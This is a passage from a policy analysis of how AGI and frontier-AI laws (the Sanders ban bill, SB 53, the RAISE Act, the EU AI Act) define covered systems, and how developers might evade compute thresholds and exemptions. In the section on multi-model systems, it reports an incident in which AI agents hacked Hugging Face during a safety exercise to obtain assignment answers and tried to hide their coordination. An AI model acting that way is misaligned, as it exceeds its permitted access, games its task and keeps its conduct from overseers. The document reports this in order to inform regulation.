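Another proposal was to reverse the burden of proof and define AGI as anything except a "verifiably incapable system". A model might qualify as incapable if its developer had trained it only on narrow data, such as protein structures, or if a regulator had approved it. Critics replied that this was like defining a nuclear weapon as anything not proved harmless, which would include a glass of tap water. But one of the replies also gave a reasonable answer to this objection, which is that simple exemptions can deal with most of the harmless cases. For example, nothing made of paper or built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon.

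Congress could do something similar by exempting small models and older designs and requiring approval for the rest, which is in effect a licensing system. It would still make mistakes, but more of them would delay harmless models and fewer would let a dangerous one through. Another reader recommended starting with a definition that is too broad and trimming it as scientists learn more. That is probably easier than broadening a narrow definition, because companies will already have invested in whatever the narrow one allows.

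A law can also combine precise and fuzzy definitions. A compute threshold can determine when a company must notify the regulator and wait, and a broader description of the forbidden system can guide the regulator's decision. The company then knows when to ask permission, even if it cannot be certain of the answer. Hernandez would still want lawyers to help write the broader description, because developers will instruct their own lawyers to find a way around the final text.

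### Would the superintelligence bill outlaw GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The model is therefore a good test of the bill's definition.

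The summary published that day would have banned anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This wording is ambiguous. The human in the comparison could be an average adult or an expert in each field. A "broad range" need not include most tasks. An easy modification might mean one that any customer could make in an afternoon, or one that OpenAI could make with a month of further training.

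On a natural reading, Astra fits a definition of AGI that includes matching human performance. *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra had reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games. A single test does not cover a broad range of tasks, but *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also advertised the model's ability to work across browsers, spreadsheets and other desktop software much as a person does.

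A prosecutor would also quote OpenAI's own claims. Franzen reports that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That test is in some ways stricter than the one in the summary, because it requires a system to outperform humans, and at most kinds of work. If Astra passed it, Astra would almost certainly match humans across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that Brockman was promoting a product and that "could qualify" is not an admission. A court would then need test results, and the summary did not specify any tests.

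So the September 3 wording would probably have banned at least one existing product, along with any rivals of similar ability. Congress cannot punish a company for building a model before the ban existed, but the summary also covered deployment, and it did not exempt models already on sale. OpenAI might have had to withdraw Astra as soon as the law took effect. Sanders does not seem to have intended this. Axios quotes a post in which he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", a much higher standard.

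Press reports suggest that the bill introduced on September 23 is narrower. Stan says its definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call describes one that exceeds human cognition across domains. None of the three mentions matching human performance. If these paraphrases are accurate, the sponsors removed "match", and Stan's account suggests that the sponsors also replaced "a broad range" with "most". The reports do not mention whether the bill still covers systems that someone could easily modify. This matters because a model just below the threshold might cross it after a little more training.

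Astra has a better defense under the newer wording, since parity with humans is no longer enough, but the defense could still fail. A system that beats human performance in most domains is close to what OpenAI's charter calls AGI, so OpenAI would have to explain why a model it had presented as the beginning of AGI did not meet the statute's test. The result could depend on how a court counted domains. Astra would score higher if the court treated programming, mathematics and law as three domains and everything involving memory as one than if it gave memory more weight.

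Congress could settle many of these questions in the bill. It could compare systems with a typical professional in each field, have the new department publish a list of fields and tests, and define an easy modification by its cost. It could also state whether companies may keep selling models already on the market. Companies would then train their models with the list in mind, so the department would need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly. Even if the permanent ban did not cover Astra, the bill's temporary pause would probably cover work on new models of its class, since the pause depends on compute instead of intelligence.

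### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

For several years, one contract gave AGI legal consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when a system met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and Microsoft would have no right to that system. The clause was meant to keep AGI under the control of an organization with a duty to humanity, but it also let OpenAI cut off Microsoft by interpreting the definition's vague phrase "most economically valuable work".

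OpenAI and Microsoft later added the test of $100 billion in profit. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the test came from a 2023 agreement. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft would have to approve any claim that OpenAI had met the financial test, while OpenAI's board kept its separate power to declare AGI under the charter.

A profit threshold may have suited two companies that were dividing up money, because accountants can check profits much more easily than anyone can check intelligence. It would be a bad definition for a safety law, since a very profitable chatbot could qualify as AGI while a superhuman system that OpenAI used only for its own research might not.

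In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would now change less, because Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would still stop once the panel confirmed AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who has traced the clause's history, reports that a joint statement on February 27, 2026 confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged.

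Two months later, new terms announced on April 27 removed the clause. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) explains that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what it owes. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, the claim therefore had no consequence under the contracts. If he had made it before April and OpenAI had followed with a formal declaration, the panel might have had to rule on it. The US government review that Brockman cited was voluntary, and Europe has no check before a model's release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says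 AGI has arrived*).

Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a verbal definition, a profit target and a panel of experts, then settled on a fixed date. A workable definition may still be possible, since the companies also had commercial reasons to want predictable payments. But Congress cannot copy their solution, because a date does not identify which systems to forbid.

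The expert panel is the most useful part of the arrangement for legislators, but they would have to change what triggers its review. Under the contract, the panel acted only after OpenAI had declared AGI, which OpenAI had a financial reason to do. A company facing a ban would have a strong reason not to declare it, so a regulator would need the power to begin an assessment itself and to see the company's unreleased models.

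## Can a developer stay under a compute threshold and still build a stronger system?

Most laws on frontier AI start from training compute because counting arithmetic operations is much easier than judging intelligence. This approach relies on researchers' finding that more training compute improves language models by a fairly predictable amount. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the correlation as strong for any given type of model. Caputo (2025) points out that these "scaling laws" let a regulator roughly predict what a new model will be able to do, and that governments can find the few companies training at frontier scale by tracking the resources they use.

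A compute threshold also exempts small companies, since only rich ones can afford to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. And officials can apply it without defining a model's abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that it is not feasible to list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do. They use compute instead because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. They call compute an imperfect proxy and say the Commission may change its approach.

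The imperfection matters most when a company can get the same improvement from computing that the law doesn't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four techniques that allow this: fine-tuning, reusing older models, expanding a model, and heavier inference. Developers use these ordinary engineering techniques mainly to save money or improve their products, but they could also use them to stay under a threshold without hiding anything.

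### How much training compute can a developer save?

A developer with a model just under a threshold could keep training it, call the extra work fine-tuning, and argue that fine-tuning doesn't count toward the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order left unclear whether it does. But counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, one model-sharing website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

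One recommendation is to count fine-tuning only when its total compute, in one run or several, exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2% reduction in error is about the smallest that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance, and it takes 14.4% more compute, because 0.98^(−1/0.15) is about 1.144. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 15% of that compute would cost roughly $15 million, so the rule would not affect hobbyists or most universities.

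A developer could also exploit the 15% rule by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adding 14%, reaching about 1.03 × 10^26 without having to count the addition. Even small amounts of fine-tuning can matter. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research in which a change of training method greatly improved a model's performance using only 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. Developers also now do much more training after pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report estimates that this stage takes 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute, so the 15% line would now fall within the range of normal practice. Many observers expect the share to rise.

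Reusing an older model can save much more compute. The best-known method is distillation, and in one comparison the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. In kickstarting, trained systems demonstrate tasks to a new one, which can eventually surpass them. One kickstarted system needed only about a tenth as many training steps to match a system trained from scratch. Reincarnation uses earlier systems to speed up a new one's reinforcement learning.

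Pistillo and Villalobos assume that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, but they acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not explicitly designed to measure savings. Ten may be too high for a company trying to build AGI, because reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the older model, but only two to five when the aim was to beat it.

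They also describe a developer that trains an "incognito" model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. This could get around a law that applies only when a model is released. A ban on building would cover the unreleased model, but inspectors could enforce it only if they knew about the model.

One fix is to regulate any student model whose teacher crossed the threshold, but this misses students whose teachers were just below it. The other fix is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. That catches more students but gives the regulator more companies to watch. Fewer than 40 organizations had trained models above 10^24 by the end of 2024, but small teams can afford distillation. Six people developed Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

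Model expansion means adding new, untrained parts to a trained network. The larger network learns faster than one built from scratch because some of its weights are already trained. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. In the simplest version, the developer keeps each stage of training under the limit, which a law can address by counting the compute from all stages together. To account for the compute saved as well, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower a 10^26 threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 if legislators want to be cautious.

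A developer can also strengthen a system without more training by running the finished model longer on each question. For most tasks, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 100 times as much training. The benefits then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. These exceptions are unfortunate because mathematics and coding are the skills a company would most want in a system that does AI research.

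Newer figures vary widely. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, also suggests that using more compute for inference might replace 100 times as much training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a much bolder claim by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who likened the approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

The proposed repair converts the extra inference into equivalent training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations but run at 1,000 times its efficient level of inference would count as a 10^26 model. This is harder to apply than the other repairs because the company or its customers can change the amount of inference at any time, so the law would have to specify which setting counts. Pistillo and Villalobos think companies may be discouraged from using this gap because every answer costs more. That is probably right for a company serving millions of customers, but less so for one that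 wants a few very good answers for its own research.

### How does each law count?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to count the compute for the first training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" they apply to an earlier model. It has no 15% allowance. The law does not mention distillation, and a student model is not obviously a modification of its teacher, because the developer may train it from scratch.

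The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally went further, covering a distilled model if its teacher used more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause applied only when a larger model was used to train a smaller one of similar ability, and it did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York now uses California's counting rule almost word for word.

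The EU counts the most compute, including the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to train the model further. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a distilled model's total also includes the compute of the model it was distilled from. That explanation concerns the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which helps identify general-purpose models, but legislators could count compute the same way for a higher threshold.

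Suppose a law applies above 10^26 operations. A company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with 4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A law that counts only the original run would not cover the model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would not have covered it either, because the bill counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already over the threshold. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, and the EU's method would all put the model over 10^26. The 15% rule would too, because the extra training uses half as much compute as the original run.

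Now suppose the company leaves the 8 × 10^25 model as it is and uses it as a teacher to train a student model with 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would count only the student's 3 × 10^25. The EU's method would add the teacher's compute, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If the teacher had used 2 × 10^26 operations, the original RAISE Act would also have covered the student, whose compute would cost about $30 million at 2024 prices.

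| Counting rule, applied to a 10^26 threshold | 8 × 10^25 model with 4 × 10^25 more training | 3 × 10^25 student of an 8 × 10^25 teacher | 3 × 10^25 student of a 2 × 10^26 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run only | Under | Under | Under |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Over | Under | Under |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Unclear | Under | Over |
| EU method | Over | Over | Over |
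| Repairs by Pistillo and Villalobos (15% rule; threshold ten times lower for reused models) | Over | Over | Over |

The EU's method is the hardest of the existing rules to get around, but it will sometimes cover the wrong models. If a company distills a very large model into one small enough to run on a phone, the small model's total would include all the compute used to train the large one. And a company that distills another developer's model may not know how much compute that developer used, since developers often keep this secret.

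The result can also depend on who does the extra training. If one company trains the 8 × 10^25 model and another adds the 4 × 10^25, the finished model is over California's threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and on a natural reading neither company fits that definition. California could argue that the definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run, and a court would have to decide.

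New York deals better with companies that cooperate. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that divided the work to stay under the threshold could count as one. Bank-reporting law similarly forbids customers to split a transaction to avoid a report. New York's definition would not help if the second company modified a freely available model without the first company's involvement.

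The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify other people's models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of a modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second company in the example used half, so it would qualify. The Commission set the threshold high so that most businesses could adapt models freely, and even a company above it has to document only its own changes. But a company could add 2.6 × 10^25 operations to the 8 × 10^25 model, more than OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4, without becoming a provider under this test.

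### How quickly does a fixed threshold weaken?

Even a perfect count would mean less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every h months, then after t months a threshold T allows a model as capable as one that would have needed

E = T × 2^(t/h)

operations when the law passed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that h was about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14. At eight months, a developer that stayed just under 10^26 operations could, after two years, build what would originally have taken 8 × 10^26. Across the plausible range, the threshold would weaken by between three and 28 times. The estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023, before reasoning systems became common, so the current rate could be quite different.

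This is a serious problem for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because its pause would apply from 10^25 operations and might last for years. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, lawmakers or regulators would have to halve the threshold just as often to keep the pause equally strict.

Existing laws allow for updates, but usually not for lowering the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, so that they continue to cover models "at the frontier" and developers with ample resources. As the largest training runs grow, that could well mean raising the threshold. This makes sense for a disclosure law, because regulators want to hear from the leading companies and leave the rest alone. A ban on a dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls as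 developers learn to produce that ability with less compute, since it remains just as dangerous.

California's legislature would also have to pass any change. The European Commission can act more quickly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself and may take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. The Center would prefer an evolving definition based on abilities, but regulators would then face the difficulties of measuring ability, which compute thresholds were supposed to avoid.

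### No threshold law counts inference

In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference compute. Ansari did not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but their rules for counting compute mention only training and modification. Both laws require large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, but this duty applies only to models that exceed the training threshold, and inference compute doesn't count toward that threshold.

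Regulators would have some tools if legislators wanted to close this gap. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Under a ban on AGI, that company might be the developer, using its own model on its own computers, and it would have every reason not to cooperate. Monitoring users' individual questions would also intrude on their privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

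Training totals are currently not much easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no regime can independently verify the totals companies report or determine whether a developer has spread its training across many small sites.

### Are thresholds still worth having?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, thinks compute thresholds are a poor basis for regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early 2024 essay, he argues that compute differs from other measures of size because it is a cost. American banking law imposes stricter rules on larger banks, but banks still want to grow. AI companies want to get the same result with less compute even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

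Ball sees problems with a compute threshold whether legislators raise it or keep it fixed. If they raise it as the largest models grow, smaller companies will soon reach the same abilities without any oversight. A fixed threshold will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would still accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The company had used reinforcement learning to make a model that reasoned before answering, rather than the much larger version of GPT-4 that many people had expected. A small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have been below SB 1047's threshold.

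They also expect compute to become harder to count. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, and the law would have to specify whether to count the repeated work. Some future models may keep learning while people use them, which would blur the distinction between training and inference. A company might also use a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, then train a new model with it and stay below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be regulated in one state but not another.

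Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points, but they reply that a threshold is only a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. In their earlier paper on the role of compute thresholds, Pistillo and colleagues would combine thresholds with tests of ability and monitoring after release. Ansari considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

The EU's law already works partly this way. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with only about 10^24 operations.

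The filter argument is convincing for laws on testing and disclosure, where missing one model may not matter much. It is less convincing when the law bans any system above the threshold, because a developer could lawfully finish its system by staying just below it. And while few companies would redesign a model to avoid publishing a safety report, many might do so to avoid a ban.

Several proposals for international agreements try to reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring and a higher one for prohibition. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers. Those four set the threshold for prohibition between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The strictest, the draft treaty on superintelligence discussed earlier, also limits later training to 10^23. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins. A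 wide gap between the licensing and prohibition thresholds at least gives a regulator the chance to examine models before they reach the prohibited level.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. In their sample wording, the law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties could then cover everything it does, including security, internal use and the handling of secret algorithms. It could not escape the law by moving its spending from training to inference research, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

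One objection is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. The paper answers that American law has dealt with this before. Courts can treat related companies as one in bankruptcy and labor cases, and banking regulators look at who controls a group. Such an attempt would probably also be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. A compute threshold has the same weakness, since better algorithms reduce both the cost of a given ability and the number of operations it requires. Defining "research" also brings back some of the vagueness that a compute threshold avoids. Their sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning comparable to human thought, which would leave a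 lot of room for legal dispute.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but a revenue test can exclude important developers. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act impose most of their duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup with billions from investors and nothing to sell would avoid those duties even if it trained the world's most powerful model. The original RAISE Act would have covered it, because that version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models.

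A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating all the risky activities of any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Training an unreleased teacher model of that size would then bring the company's later, smaller models under the law too. The rule would not cover a company that had only distilled other developers' models.

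## What other gaps in wording could a developer use?

Even a law that measures compute perfectly can miss a dangerous model because of how it defines a release, a researcher or a company. A 2025 paper by Yew and colleagues looks for such gaps in the EU's AI Act and sorts them into three levels. At the first, a company arranges its work so that the law doesn't apply at all. At the second, it qualifies for one of the law's exemptions. At the third, it accepts some regulation but gets its system into a category with lighter duties.

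When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers stayed outside the law's scope by using radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities. Breeders had used radiation for decades and the EU's directive expressly exempted it, so this was less evasive than it sounds. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record, which brought newer gene-editing techniques under the law.

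A developer could use an exemption the way Japan did for whaling. International rules let countries kill whales for scientific research, and Japan killed about 330 a year under this exemption. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic program did not qualify, partly because the planned catch was out of proportion to the research aims. Japan then designed a new research program with a smaller catch and was hunting again by the end of 2015.

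For example, Chrysler designed a small car, sold as a 2001 model, to count as a "light truck", a category with less demanding environmental rules than the one for passenger cars.

The definition of creative compliance that Yew and colleagues use has three tests. A scheme must obey the law's wording, which excludes plain lawbreaking, and defeat the law's intent, which excludes a company that just stops selling a risky product. It must also leave the company better off than complying would. A ban on AGI would make this last test much easier to meet. Complying with the AI Act might cost a company a few hundred thousand euros, so only a cheap scheme would leave it better off. Complying with a ban means giving up a product that could be worth many billions, and a company might restructure its whole business to avoid that.

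Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies using any of these routes against the AI Act, so they rely on older examples. The Act was new, and no court had interpreted it. Disputes over its wording may also stay private. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. Most of the gaps below are therefore possibilities inferred from a law's wording, and nobody has shown that a developer is using them.

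### Models that never leave the company

Laws on frontier AI mostly concern models that outsiders can use, because outsiders can see a release, as Kwon and Casper observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). But a developer can get a lot of value from a model without releasing it, especially if the model can help build the next one. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public.

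California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available "to a third party", so a model that stays inside the company never needs the public report that the law requires at release. Large developers must still send the state summaries of internal risks every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", but the public cannot see them.

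New York will be slightly stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state must agree to any different schedule. Large developers must also have a disclosure statement on file if they "develop, deploy, or operate" such a model there. This is only a registration requirement, since the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts, but a ban would need to use the same three verbs.

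According to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, it is an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Its rules for general-purpose models apply once the model is placed on the market. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that internal models usually meet this test too. A model needs tools and software around it to do useful research, and these make it part of a system. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

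The same recital contains the exemption for purely internal processes described earlier. That exemption may be little help to a developer close to AGI, because under the recital's next sentence, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, recitals only guide interpretation, and a developer that used its model solely in California could argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU. The Commission had promised to clarify what developers must do before a model reaches the market, but a law firm's analysis, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

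The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems to close the gap completely. According to Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, no person or entity may "develop or deploy" a superintelligent system, so a company could not defend itself by saying it had never released the system.

Other legislators could make the same repair by applying their law to training and internal use as well as release. They should also be careful with exceptions for outside testers. SB 53 doesn't count sharing a model with a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it as deployment. That is sensible for safety testing, but it would also let a developer share an unreleased model with a business partner and call the arrangement joint development. A narrower exception would cover only evaluators who are barred from using the model's outputs for anything else.

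### Exemptions for research, open release and national security

Research exemptions are especially risky in a law on AGI, because developers build AGI by doing research and would probably use AGI to do more research. The *EU AI Act* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues point out that the exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could classify a project as research, let the results end up in its products, and deliberately avoid finding out how that happened.

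Pistillo reads the exemption much more narrowly. The word "sole" excludes a model with any second purpose, and another recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. On this reading, a company could claim the exemption for a small model trained to study how deception arises, but not for a model that improves its next product. But a company might discover something about how networks learn through pure science, then use it in a training run three months later.

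EU chemicals law also favors scientific research, but only under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year. An AI law could close the gap in a similar way, by exempting only research below a fixed amount of compute. Pistillo is unsure how far this comparison should go, since some pure science is enormous (the Large Hadron Collider, for example) and EU privacy law defines research without mentioning scale. This objection is reasonable for a law on product safety, but under a ban on AGI, very large experiments are what the legislature wants to control. Researchers could apply for a licence for those that deserve an exception.

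New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions, without that limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. The phrase "to the extent" limits what a university can do for a corporate sponsor, but a company that later used a model trained at Empire AI could argue that it had not trained a frontier model itself. The simplest fix is to end the exemption when anyone outside the institution gets the model.

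Open release is an odd basis for an exemption, because it is irreversible. The EU exempts systems "released under free and open-source licences" from the AI Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other rules. It also exempts open general-purpose models from some duties. Yew and colleagues warn of "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption while withholding documentation or releasing a model that is too expensive for most people to run. The exemption for general-purpose models does not cover those with systemic risk, which closes this gap for the most capable models. SB 53 has no open-source exemption, and its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model. A ban on AGI should follow these examples and allow no exemption for open release above its threshold.

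The EU's national security exemption covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization does the work, so a private contractor can benefit from it. Because of the word "exclusively", the contractor would lose the exemption by selling the same system to civilians. That protects consumers but doesn't stop the contractor from building the system. In California, a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk can leave out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

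The September 3 summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mentions no exemption for national security. But American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The summary also refers to any "entity", which may or may not cover the Pentagon. A bill can settle this by stating that it binds federal agencies and their contractors. If Congress wants an exception, it could require the president to authorize each project in writing and notify the intelligence committees, so that a company could not decide for itself that its work was for defense.

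### Older models

New laws often exempt existing products temporarily. The European Commission (2025) explains that the AI Act will apply from August 2, 2027 to general-purpose models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025". Newer models had no such delay. This gives a company a reason to keep improving an old model instead of launching a new one. The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a much stronger version could arguably keep its exemption until the deadline.

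The gap is temporary, and it doesn't affect the Act's list of banned practices, which applies to every system whatever its date. SB 53 has no exemption by date either. It covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", so models from before the law count too.

Under a ban, even a temporary exemption could last too long. A legislature that wants to let companies keep selling existing models could exempt each model only as it existed on a set date. Any further training, beyond small security fixes, would end the exemption. The developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the weights, making it easy to check whether the model had changed.

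### Many small models and new labels

A company can also build a system from several models. One might plan, another write code and a third check the results, with ordinary software passing messages between them. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to "a foundation model", so the law counts compute separately for each one. Five models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations each would use 2 × 10^26 in total, twice the threshold, but none would be a frontier model.

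Combining several weaker models does not necessarily produce a stronger one, and a company might well do better by training a single large model. But groups of AI agents can do things their developers did not expect. Axios reports that in the OpenAI incident Sanders cited, the agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a safety exercise to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their coordination. A regulator that examined one agent at a time could miss such behavior.

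The superintelligence bill forbids a "system" with certain abilities, however many models it contains. A law based on compute could add up the operations used to train all the models that a developer designs to work together. This should not cover many ordinary products. A phone may contain dozens of small models, but their combined training compute would be far below 10^26 operations.

Changing a system's description can cost a developer even less than changing its design. Yew and colleagues give the example of education, where the EU's AI Act places heavy duties on AI systems for certain uses. A company could market the same software as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, and face fewer requirements. The Act encourages this by defining a system's "intended purpose" partly through the provider's own instructions and advertising.

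The Commission has started to respond, publishing draft guidelines on classification on May 19, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* summarizes the approach as "substance, not presentation". It also describes a new ban, starting December 2, 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to purpose-built apps and to general-purpose generators without reasonable safeguards, so a company can't escape it by calling its product general.

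In California, by contrast, a developer would benefit from labeling its model as specialized. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A developer could argue that a system designed only to write software or conduct AI research is not designed for generality, even if it were the most dangerous model in the state. Legislators could fix this by dropping the reference to design and basing the definition on what the model can do, or what someone could easily modify it to do.

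A company could also get around rules on automation by giving a person nominal control. The EU defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, and Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might add a "human veneer", an employee who formally makes each decision but nearly always accepts the AI's advice. The SAFE AI Act's possible limit on fully automated AI research would have the same problem. A company could have one researcher approve thousands of experiments a day and claim that people were still in charge. A better rule would require reviewers to have enough time, information and authority to reject work, and would let evaluators check how often reviewers reject it.

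### Dividing the work between companies

SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates to determine whether the developer is large, but it does not combine their compute. Two subsidiaries of one parent could therefore each do part of the training and argue that neither had trained a frontier model. New York's phrase about persons "acting in concert", discussed earlier, is probably enough to stop this. California could get much the same result by applying its affiliate rule to compute too.

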